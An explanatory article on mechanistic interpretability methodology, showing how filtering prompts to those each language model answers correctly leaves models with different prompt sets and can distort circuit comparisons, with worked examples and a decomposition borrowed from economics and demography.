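# Filtering interpretability prompts to those a language model answers correctly, and comparing models on different subsets

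## What does it mean to keep only the prompts a model gets right?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining and altering its internal parts. To study a language model, they usually pick a narrow task, write hundreds or thousands of prompts for it, and search for the parts of the model that produce the right answer. Many of them first run the model on every prompt and discard the ones it answers wrongly, since those prompts seem unlikely to show how it produces right answers.

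When a study compares several models, keeping only the prompts each model gets right leaves the models with different sets of prompts. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same 9,532 pairs of prompts and kept between 4,300 and 4,734 pairs for each. If two of those models then seem to work differently inside, the difference may come from the models or from the prompts that were kept. The choice of prompts can change a result considerably. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), the component that contributed most to factual recall in Pythia-6.9B was in layer 4 when the model was tested on its own set of facts, and in layer 16 when it was tested on facts shared across models, which were also easier.

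### Circuits and how researchers find them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, as a candidate for the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are built from layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. A *circuit* is a subgraph of these components and their connections that, researchers argue, carries out a particular task. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 attention heads. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections, or edges, in this model and look for circuits that use 1–2% of them.

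The best-known task is indirect object identification, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced most of GPT-2 small's ability at this task to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

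Researchers usually score the answer by its *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A positive value means that "Mary" is more probable than "John". *Distilled Circuits* (2025) notes that a difference of x makes the correct token e^x times as likely as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that value, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the other.

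To find the model components that produce the answer, researchers pair this *clean prompt* with a *corrupted prompt*, a near-copy that calls for a different answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the correct answer becomes "John". The logit difference is still "Mary" minus "John", so it should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

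The basic experiment is *activation patching*, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs (activations) of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

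Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and overwriting one attention head in the corrupted run raises it to −1. This restores one of the five lost logits, so the effect is 0.2, where 1 means full recovery. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability for measuring this effect, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

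Patching edges one at a time is slow, because each edge needs its own run. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, estimates all the effects together. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) × (average gradient of the loss at v's input)

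The loss can be the logit difference with its sign flipped, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as v's input changes. The product is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the corrupted signal were sent along that edge. An older version of the method took the gradient only at the clean prompt, where it can be close to zero even though a complete swap would change the answer. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, made by mixing the vectors that represent their tokens; Hanna and colleagues use five. Researchers then build a circuit from as few high-scoring edges as they need.

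Whether a circuit will do depends on its *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. If the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit gives the same output as the full model reading that prompt. With made-up logits for the John and Mary prompt:

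| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Circuit only | 14.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Empty circuit | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 |

f = (2.0 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8

This circuit would just meet the 80% threshold that Tigges and colleagues set but miss the 85% that Punzo and colleagues require. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the circuit separates the two names more widely than the whole model does.

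A separate measure, *edge overlap* (intersection over union, or IoU), describes how similar two circuits are. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 60 in common, have an overlap of 60/140, or about 0.43. Both circuits must come from the same list of possible edges, so the measure suits repeated searches in one model, or models with identical layouts.

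### Four ways to count a prompt as right

The loosest filter keeps a prompt if its logit difference is positive, meaning that the model scores the correct name, "Mary", above "John", regardless of how it scores other words. This removes very few indirect-object prompts, since GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time in tests by Wang and colleagues. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) use essentially the same rule to sort prompts into successes and errors, but they study both groups. GPT-2 small got 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one of their test sets wrong.

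A model with a fixed leaning towards "Mary" would pass that filter without tracking who gave the drink to whom. The two-sign filter prevents this by requiring a positive logit difference on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this pattern as the mark of a correctly functioning circuit. Punzo and colleagues apply this filter to pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the", where the first verb suits a person and the second an inanimate cause. No single next word is correct, so they take the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtract the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. GPT-2 small passed on 49.5% of pairs, Llama 3.2 3B on 49.7%, Gemma 3 4B on 45.9% and Qwen 3 4B on 45.1%.

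Those figures are lower than 99.3%, but chance is also lower here. Punzo and colleagues put it at 25%, because two random guesses are both right a quarter of the time. That baseline assumes random signs, whereas a model that ignored the verb would give both prompts in a pair the same score and pass no pairs.

The two-sign filter also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompts. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. The corrupted prompt then has no right answer, so there is no sign to check.

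A stricter filter requires the correct token to rank first in the entire vocabulary. "Gave a drink to" can continue with "the" or "her", so "Mary" can beat "John" and still lose to an ordinary word. In the GPT-2 small tests by Wang and colleagues, the right name received only 49% of the probability on average. Mueller and colleagues scored four models on indirect objects both ways:

| Model | Right name beats the other name | Right name ranks first |
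|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With the loose rule, all four models keep nearly every prompt. The strict rule removes 29% of the prompts for the largest model and 1% for the Qwen model, so the choice of filter alone can determine whether the models end up with different prompts. In the part of the benchmark about locating specific variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model gets the original prompt, or any altered prompt used with it, wrong. This is stricter than the two-sign filter when the altered prompt calls for the opposite answer. A first-rank rule applied only to the clean prompt would not be stricter, because it doesn't check the corrupted prompt.

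Some researchers also require a minimum margin, a term with two meanings in this literature. For Zhang and colleagues, the margin is the gap between the right answer and its strongest rival on one prompt. For Punzo and colleagues, it is the logit difference on the clean prompt minus that on the corrupted prompt, and they select pairs where it exceeds 0.5. The John and Mary pair above, with logit differences of +3 and −2, therefore has a margin of 5. This margin is also the denominator of the faithfulness formula, which Punzo and colleagues compute for each pair before averaging, so their threshold also excludes pairs where dividing by nearly zero would produce extreme values. Hanna and colleagues set a minimum difference in probability for one task, naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). They excluded prompts on which the right categories led the wrong ones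 by less than 0.1, and kept 198.

### Five prompts and two models

The table below gives invented logit differences for two imaginary models, A and B. Each prompt follows the John and Mary pattern, and its corrupted version changes the giver.

| Clean prompt (right answer) | A, clean | A, corrupted | B, clean | B, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to (Mary) | +3.0 | −2.0 | +2.1 | −1.7 |
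| 2. When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to (Tom) | +1.2 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3. When Paul and Lucy went to the office, Paul gave a book to (Lucy) | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | −1.1 |
| 4. When Sara and Mark went to the school, Sara gave a pen to (Mark) | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| 5. When Emma and Jack went to the station, Emma gave a ticket to (Jack) | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

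Logit differences cannot settle which token ranks first overall, so suppose that "the" outranks "Mark" when model B reads prompt 4, and that the right name comes first in every other pair that passes the two-sign filter. The filters then leave these prompts:

| Filter | Model A keeps | Model B keeps | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit difference | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
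| Right sign on both prompts | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Right name ranks first on both prompts | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| The same, with a clean-minus-corrupted margin above 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1 |

In the two-sign row, both models score three out of five, but a third of each model's prompts are missing from the other's set. Reporting only their accuracy would not show this difference. In the last row, prompt 3 drops out for model A because its margin is only 0.3, although A answers both versions correctly.

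### Dropping a whole task

Filtering prompts keeps a model in the comparison on a task, using only the prompts it answers correctly, while leaving out a task the model does badly removes the model from that comparison. Mueller and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis is generally not very meaningful unless the model performs the task well. GPT-2 small got 6% of their multiple-choice questions right, and their circuit results for that model cover only indirect objects. Hanna and colleagues likewise left out tasks that are too hard for GPT-2 small.

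Researchers can also keep a weak model and qualify the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. It reports that a common core of edges recovers at least 99% of circuit performance, but this finding applies only to the models with more than 70 million parameters.

### Full, retained and shared sets

The *full set* is all the prompts for a task before any are removed based on a model's answers. Researchers may already have removed some for other reasons. Punzo and colleagues generated 20,000 pairs, removed implausible sentences to leave 16,305, and then kept the 9,532 in which the key noun and verb are each a single token in all four models. Both cuts were the same for every model, so the 9,532 pairs are the full set for their comparison.

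A model's *retained set* is the prompts left after the researchers remove those it gets wrong. The *shared set* is the prompts that appear in every compared model's retained set. In the invented example, the full set is prompts 1 to 5. The two-sign filter retains prompts 1, 2 and 3 for model A and prompts 1, 3 and 4 for model B, so the shared set is prompts 1 and 3. Adding a third model can only shrink the shared set or leave it unchanged.

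## Why do researchers filter, and how do published comparisons choose their prompts?

Researchers who look for a circuit usually want to explain how a model gets a task right. Patching gives every component a score on any pair of prompts, whether or not the model can do the task, so the highest-scoring components will always look like a circuit. If the model is only guessing, or repeating the last name in the text, the circuit describes that behavior instead. Tigges and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced circuits through the training of the Pythia models. They consider the circuits from early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) generally not meaningful, because the models performed poorly at that stage.

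This is a good reason to leave out a task that a model cannot do, but a wrong answer does not prove that the mechanism is missing. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven models on closing parentheses in lines of code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the right next token is three closing parentheses. GPT-2 XL got none of these three-parenthesis prompts right. When the researchers amplified the output of five of its 1,200 attention heads, its accuracy rose to 100%. Those heads had already been contributing to the right answer, but the rest of the model had outweighed them. A correctness filter would have removed every three-parenthesis prompt, leaving none on which to find these heads.

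### Small denominators and lucky guesses

Filtering also keeps the scores stable. Faithfulness is divided by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, and on some prompts this gap is close to zero. Suppose that on nine prompts the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the empty circuit −2.0 and the circuit 2.0. Faithfulness is then 0.8 on each. On a tenth prompt, the full model's output barely changes between the clean and corrupted versions, and the logit differences are 0.2 for the full model, 0.1 for the empty circuit and −0.9 for the circuit. Faithfulness on this prompt is −1.0 / 0.1 = −10, which lowers the average over all ten prompts to −0.28. Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing, which gives 35.0 / 45.1, or 0.78. If they average the per-prompt scores instead, they need some way to remove the tenth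 prompt.

The gap can also be negative. If the full model has a logit difference of −1.0 and the empty circuit +1.0, a circuit that exactly reproduces the model's wrong answer has a faithfulness of 1, while a circuit that gives the right answer, with a logit difference of +0.5, scores only 0.25. These values make sense in a study of errors, but averaging them with values from correct answers produces a number that describes neither the model's errors nor its correct answers.

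Rai and colleagues say they filtered to reduce noise in the scores of individual components. Guessing is one source of noise, but a correctness filter removes only the wrong guesses. If a model can work out 20% of the answers on a two-choice task and guesses the rest, it gets 60% right, and two-thirds of those right answers are lucky guesses. If the researchers require right answers to both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the guesses are independent, they keep 40% of the pairs, and half of those are luck. For a model that can work out 90% of the answers, even requiring a right answer to only one prompt in each pair leaves only about 5% luck. Filtering therefore cannot make a task suitable if the model mostly guesses on it, and researchers often also require a minimum accuracy on the whole task.

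Noise can come from the sample of prompts as well as from guessing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, describes one team's observation that EAP-IG scores varied between samples of prompts from the same task, with some edges scoring positive in one sample and negative in another. Two retained sets of prompts could therefore give different circuits even in the same model.

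### A minimum accuracy for the task, or a filter on each prompt

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses both approaches. Its causal variable track tests methods for locating a quantity inside a model, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

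A model that cannot add 17 and 25 would probably fail this test wherever it stores the carry, so there is a strong case for the track's rule of dropping any example if the model answers either the original or the altered version wrong. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining errors as a possible extension.

The filter leaves the two models in the addition test with different prompts. The scores below are for each method's best layer:

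| | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on addition | 65% | 96% |
| Score with distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space | 35 | 65 |
| Score with a learned mask over single dimensions | 43 | 58 |
| Score with a learned mask over sparse autoencoder features | 44 | 55 |

Gemma-2 2B can keep at most 65% of the examples, and the rule on altered prompts lowers this further. With one altered prompt per example and independent errors, it would keep about 42%, compared with 92% for Llama-3.1 8B. The main conclusions of Mueller and colleagues should hardly be affected by this difference, because they are about methods, and all methods within a column are tested on the same prompts. It would be riskier to compare the columns and infer that Llama-3.1 8B represents the carry more cleanly. Gemma-2 2B may get different sums right, perhaps with fewer carries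 among them, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish that from a difference in how the models add.

Mueller and colleagues mention no filter on individual prompts in their description of the circuit track. They rely on a minimum accuracy for each combination of model and task, which Arad and colleagues put at 75%, so prompts that a model gets wrong can stay in. One of the track's two metrics, the circuit-model distance, suits these prompts because a circuit does well on it by matching the whole model, including its errors. The metric measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

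Whether a model meets even a simple accuracy threshold depends on how researchers count correct answers. On the indirect object identification task, Llama-3.1 8B meets a 75% threshold if the correct name only has to rank above the other name, but not if it has to rank first among all possible next tokens.

If researchers keep a task only for models that reach a minimum accuracy on it, those models share the same prompts for that task, but the set of tasks can differ between models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 137 pairs of task variants, such as indirect-object sentences in the active and passive voice. The GPT-2 pairs cover only indirect objects and sequence completion, and all the arithmetic pairs come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Comparing the two models' averages over all pairs would therefore be unfair, because the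 averages cover different tasks. Comparing the models on indirect objects alone would avoid this problem.

### Prompts chosen separately for each model

Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in the same seven models, with a separate search for each number of closing parentheses from one to four. For each number, they started with 350 training prompts, removed those the model got wrong, and generated new ones until they were back to 350, so a weak model did not end up with fewer prompts than a strong one. They made corrupted prompts by adding an opening parenthesis, and kept only those on which the model preferred the new right answer to the old one. They relaxed this requirement when no corrupted prompt met it, but still required the model to answer the clean prompts correctly. They skipped the search when a model got every prompt wrong.

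| Model | Accuracy, three parentheses | Accuracy, four parentheses | Heads in the three-parenthesis circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1,264 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 3,454 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 6,748 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | no circuit |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 50 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 146 |

The last column counts a head once for each position in the text where the circuit uses it, so the count for GPT-2 Small can exceed the model's 144 heads.

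Rai and colleagues' main claim is that amplifying reliable heads corrects the errors in nearly every model. They tested this on 150 prompts for each number of parentheses, without removing any, so filtering cannot have produced the improvement. They used a filtered test set only to measure the circuits' faithfulness.

Rai and colleagues also report that amplifying heads chosen from the circuits works in models with more than a billion parameters and fails in smaller ones. Filtering could affect this comparison more, because the heads are ranked using filtered prompts and the smaller models have no four-parenthesis circuits to include in the ranking. The missing circuits probably don't explain the whole difference, since amplifying circuit heads still worked in GPT-2 XL, which had circuits only for one and two parentheses. Differences among the retained prompts are probably minor too, because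 prompts with the same number of parentheses differ only in a three-digit number. They also tested another explanation, that circuits include heads which do intermediate work and disrupt the model's output when amplified. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such heads to ten reliable ones cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

The circuit sizes in the table are harder to compare. Rai and colleagues added heads in rank order until average faithfulness reached 0.9. Where they had relaxed the rule for corrupted prompts, the gap in the denominator of the faithfulness score could be small or negative, which could greatly change the number of heads needed.

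Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, report how many facts they had to examine for each of two mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. The facts come from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 statements, each with a true ending and a false one. The researchers corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, rather than by using a second prompt. They kept a fact if both endings were single tokens, the true ending led the false one by at least 1.0 logits, and the noise reduced that lead by at least 0.5.

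Lu and colleagues went through the shuffled collection until they had 256 facts for each model, which took 390 facts for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B. If Mixtral's facts were spread evenly over those 581, about 84 of its 256 came from a part of the list that the researchers never reached for Qwen3. The mix of subjects also differs, with 26 facts about people's native languages in Mixtral's set and 16 in Qwen3's.

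In Qwen3, a single expert in layer 44 accounts for about half of that layer's effect and restores the right answer better than other active experts do. In Mixtral, the expert chosen in the same way does worse than the alternative, and the relevant unit seems to be the pair of experts that the model selects together. Lu and colleagues describe these as two case studies, list the retained facts among the differences between the models, and do not attribute the contrast to architecture.

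There is also good evidence that the contrast doesn't come from the choice of facts. Lu and colleagues give results for the most frequent types of fact in each set, and six types are on both lists. The figures below are for the chosen expert's advantage, in logits, over other active experts in its layer:

| Type of fact | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Country | +0.91 | −0.27 |
| Citizenship | +0.78 | −0.13 |
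| Administrative location | +1.16 | −0.56 |
| Native language | +0.41 | +0.21 |
| Language used | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Genre | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| Average, with each type counted equally | +0.57 | −0.23 |

Qwen3 has the higher value in every row, so a different mix of these types could not have reversed the result. Each value comes from only 6 to 12 facts, and the individual facts may still differ between the models. The researchers also repeated the analysis with both margin requirements halved and 512 facts per model. The contrast remained, and only 15 of the 256 facts in the new test portion had been in the old one.

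Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, make a stronger claim about architecture. They tested 17 models on CounterFact and concluded that GPT models recall facts mainly through multi-layer perceptrons in early layers, while Qwen models rely more on early attention. They sampled 100 sentences whose endings had been predicted correctly, which could mean one list for all 17 models or a separate list for each.

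A single shared list would have to suit GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, as well as a Qwen model with 14 billion, so it would probably contain mostly well-known facts. With separate lists, the larger model could be recalling more obscure facts than the smaller one. That could affect the comparison, because in *Architecture, Not Scale*, changing the facts was enough to move the most important component of Pythia-6.9B by twelve layers.

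The claim also has problems unrelated to the choice of facts. When Choe and colleagues restored clean activations in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, early attention had a large effect. But cutting off the attention layer where that effect was most concentrated reduced it by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding multi-layer perceptron. They argue that information can flow around a blocked attention layer, and they used a third test, which removes the output of five consecutive layers. This test supports their conclusion for most of the Qwen models, but one of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen gives inconsistent results. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depends on early attention in this test, although the other LLaMA models mostly resemble GPT. Testing all 17 models on the same list of facts would settle the question about the facts but leave the disagreement between the three tests unresolved.

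### The same prompts for every model

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues avoided different retained sets by using the same prompts, with no correctness filter, for every Pythia model and checkpoint. A change in a circuit between two checkpoints therefore cannot come from a change in the prompts. They used 70 prompts each for indirect objects and gendered pronouns, and 200 each for subject-verb agreement and a task about choosing a later year. Larger sets of indirect-object prompts had not given significantly better results and were harder to fit into memory.

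The drawback is that some of the models cannot do the task, and for those models the 80% threshold for a circuit is a weak test. If a model's average logit difference is 3.0, the circuit has to reach 2.4. If a model has barely begun to learn the task and its average is 0.05, the circuit has to reach only 0.04, which a few edges could do by chance.

How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Tigges and colleagues argue that the models keep using much the same algorithm to identify indirect objects as training continues. They tested this only at checkpoints where all the expected types of attention head had appeared, and they left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M, because it never learns the task, so the weak checkpoints do not affect this result.

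Their finding that larger models have larger circuits is somewhat less secure, because they averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, including those too early to do the task. The correlation between circuit size and model size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. The early checkpoints probably have little effect on the averages, since indirect-object ability appears after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training and only about 14 of the 154 checkpoints come before 8 billion. Pythia-70M is a bigger concern, because none of its indirect-object circuits describes a working mechanism, and as the smallest model it strongly influences the correlation.

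*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also kept wrong answers. It compared how three models that accept both text and images handle the same question in each form, such as counting the bananas in a list and in a picture. It required accuracy well above chance but describes no filter for correctness. The prompt sets still differ between models because tokenizers split words differently. For questions about the order of coloured objects, Pixtral-12B had 472 text prompts and the other two models had 1,865. Filtering by tokenization can also change the mix of prompts, although it does not select the ones that are easy for a model.

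On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was low in all three models, and differences between the models' prompt sets cannot explain this, because each comparison was made within one model. The wide variation in accuracy is a greater concern. Pixtral-12B got 26% of written sums and 23% of sums in images right, while Qwen2-7B-VL got 99% of the written sums right.

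Nikankin and colleagues could still find circuits for Pixtral because they measured the difference between the logit of the right answer and the logit of the answer to another, randomly chosen sum. For 56 + 14, a model can give 70 a higher logit than 31 and still answer 71. The circuit then accounts for rough estimation as much as exact addition. Pixtral's circuit for written sums contained 6% of its components, and Qwen's contained 1%. The gap in accuracy may not explain this difference, because Pixtral's circuit was also much larger than Qwen's (20% against 2%) for judging the mood of a written scene, a task on which both models scored above 97%.

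Keeping every prompt is easiest to defend when the models make few mistakes. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) keeps incorrectly answered prompts in its interventions and reports how many there were. In one experiment, Gemma answered 119 of 128 prompts correctly, Qwen 125 and Llama 116. Even if Qwen and Llama had made no errors on the same prompts, filtering would have left them with 113 prompts in common. Reporting accuracy takes almost no effort and lets readers do this calculation themselves.

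When accuracy is low, the choice to keep or discard errors can change what a result means. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares 13 models on sums written in numerals and in words. Median accuracy falls from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their numeral circuit tend to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

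If the English circuits include wrong answers, a weak model's circuit comes mostly from prompts it got wrong. Low overlap then means that English sums often fail to engage the components that handle numerals, which is close to the claim in the title. If the circuits use only right answers, a weak model has fewer prompts. At 6.8% accuracy, only 68 of 1,000 Italian sums would remain, and noisier scores from so few prompts could lower the overlap by themselves. Overlap could then correlate with accuracy even if all 13 models worked the same way. Drawing equal numbers of prompts for every model, as Rai and colleagues did, would remove this second explanation.

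### Prompts that every model gets right

A shared set contains only the questions that every model answers correctly, so it combines filtering for correctness with using the same prompts for every model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of how models learn to agree with their users, evaluates 49 checkpoints on such a set. The checkpoints answered the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. There were 1,032 questions (7.3%) that all 49 answered correctly, and the evaluation uses 1,000 of them.

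That set is large enough for many experiments, but it is not a typical sample of the exam. It leaves out nine subjects and favours those with simpler factual questions. The "miscellaneous" category supplies 157 of the 1,000 questions, high school psychology 100 and marketing 67. Some questions were lost because the evaluation cut answers off after 16 tokens and counted a response as wrong if it contained no recognisable letter choice. A question could therefore be dropped from the shared set because one model began with a long explanation, even if that model would have reached the right answer.

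## How can different retained sets distort a comparison between models?

When a measurement is an average over prompts, simple algebra can split the gap between two models into a part due to the models themselves and a part due to their different retained sets.

Let t be the measurement on one prompt, such as the effect of patching one attention head, and let t_A(S) be model A's average of t over a set of prompts S. S_A and S_B are the two models' retained sets, and I is their shared set. Then

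t_A(S_A) − t_B(S_B) = [t_A(I) − t_B(I)] + [t_A(S_A) − t_A(I)] − [t_B(S_B) − t_B(I)]

The equation holds whenever the shared set contains at least one prompt, because the two t_A(I) terms cancel, as do the two t_B(I) terms. The first bracket compares the models on the same prompts. Each of the other two is a *composition effect*, the change in one model's average between the shared set and its own retained set.

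In the earlier example with five prompts, the two-sign filter kept prompts 1, 2 and 3 for model A and prompts 1, 3 and 4 for model B. The average clean logit difference is 1.47 for A and 1.87 for B, so A is 0.40 behind. On the shared prompts, 1 and 3, the averages are 1.60 and 1.85, so A is only 0.25 behind. The other 0.15 comes from the prompts the models don't share. Prompt 2 lowers A's average by 0.13, and prompt 4 raises B's by 0.02.

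Economists use the same split to study industries in which firms open and close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, divide a change in average productivity among firms that survive, enter and exit. In their form, a composition effect is a product of two numbers:

t_A(S_A) − t_A(I) = (share of A's retained prompts outside the shared set) × (A's average on those prompts − A's average on the shared set)

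For prompt 2, this gives 1/3 × (1.2 − 1.6) = −0.13. A composition effect is therefore large only if many prompts are retained for one model but not the other, and the first model's results on those prompts are unusual.

Melitz and Polanec's work on firms also shows why each model's extra prompts should be compared with that model's own average. Older methods compared entering and exiting firms with a single benchmark, which distorted the results for Slovenian manufacturing by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.5 on every prompt in model A and 0.7 on every prompt in model B. The choice of prompts cannot affect the gap between the models, so both composition effects are zero. If researchers compared A's extra prompts with an average of the two models, they would wrongly attribute part of the gap to the prompts.

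Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use this kind of split to find out why a model does worse on new data. One model predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Most of the loss, 6.3 percentage points, remained when they compared similar people in the two states. For this comparison, they gave more weight to the kinds of people who were common in both datasets. If each prompt appears only once in a retained set, their formula gives equal weight to every prompt in both retained sets and none to the rest.

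### A difference that comes only from the prompts

A hypothetical prompt set contains 600 short and 400 long prompts. In both models, one attention head has an effect of 0.8 on every short prompt and 0.2 on every long one, where 1 means full recovery of the right answer. Model A answers 90% of each type correctly. Model B answers 90% of the short prompts correctly but only 15% of the long ones, and A answers every prompt correctly that B does.

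| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Head's average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's retained set | 540 | 360 | 0.56 |
| B's retained set | 540 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Shared set, either model | 540 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Full set, either model | 600 | 400 | 0.56 |

Someone who compared 0.56 with 0.74 would conclude that the weaker model relies more on this head, although the head has the same effect in both. The whole gap is A's composition effect. A third of A's retained prompts are outside the shared set, and the head's average effect on them is 0.2 instead of 0.74, so the composition effect is 1/3 × (0.2 − 0.74) = −0.18. Writing more prompts would not close the gap, because 100,000 prompts in the same proportions would give the same two averages.

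Demographers have long dealt with this problem. One country can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, even if the risk at each age is the same. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe how Evelyn Kitagawa separated the two causes in 1955:

- Composition: for each age group, multiply the difference in population share by the average of the two death rates, then add up the results.
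- Rates: for each age group, multiply the difference in death rates by the average of the two population shares, then add up the results.

If prompt types replace age groups, the composition part is 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.90) + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.18. The part due to rates is zero, which agrees with the split based on the shared set.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression-based version and used it to study wage differences. Many researchers now call the whole family the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, though Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the methods are identical only in special cases.

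### Real differences that shrink or disappear

Now suppose the head does matter more in model B, with an effect of 0.6 on long prompts instead of 0.2, and everything else stays the same. On the full set, B's average is 0.72 and A's is 0.56, a gap of 0.16. On the shared set, B's average is 0.78 and A's is 0.74, a gap of only 0.04. The gap shrinks because the models differ only on long prompts, which make up 40% of the full set but 10% of the shared set.

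Separate retained sets can also hide a difference completely. If B's head has an effect of 0.6 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones, both models have a retained average of 0.56. The head matters less in B, but B keeps mostly short prompts, on which the head matters most, and the two differences cancel. The table shows all three cases:

| B's effect on short and long prompts | A minus B, own retained sets | A minus B, shared set | A minus B, full set |
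|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (same as A) | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.12 |

In the second case, researchers could find the difference by reporting short and long prompts separately. The gap is 0.4 on the 60 long prompts in the shared set. This works only if they record prompt length and think to look at it. It also leaves out the long prompts that B gets wrong, where the head might behave differently.

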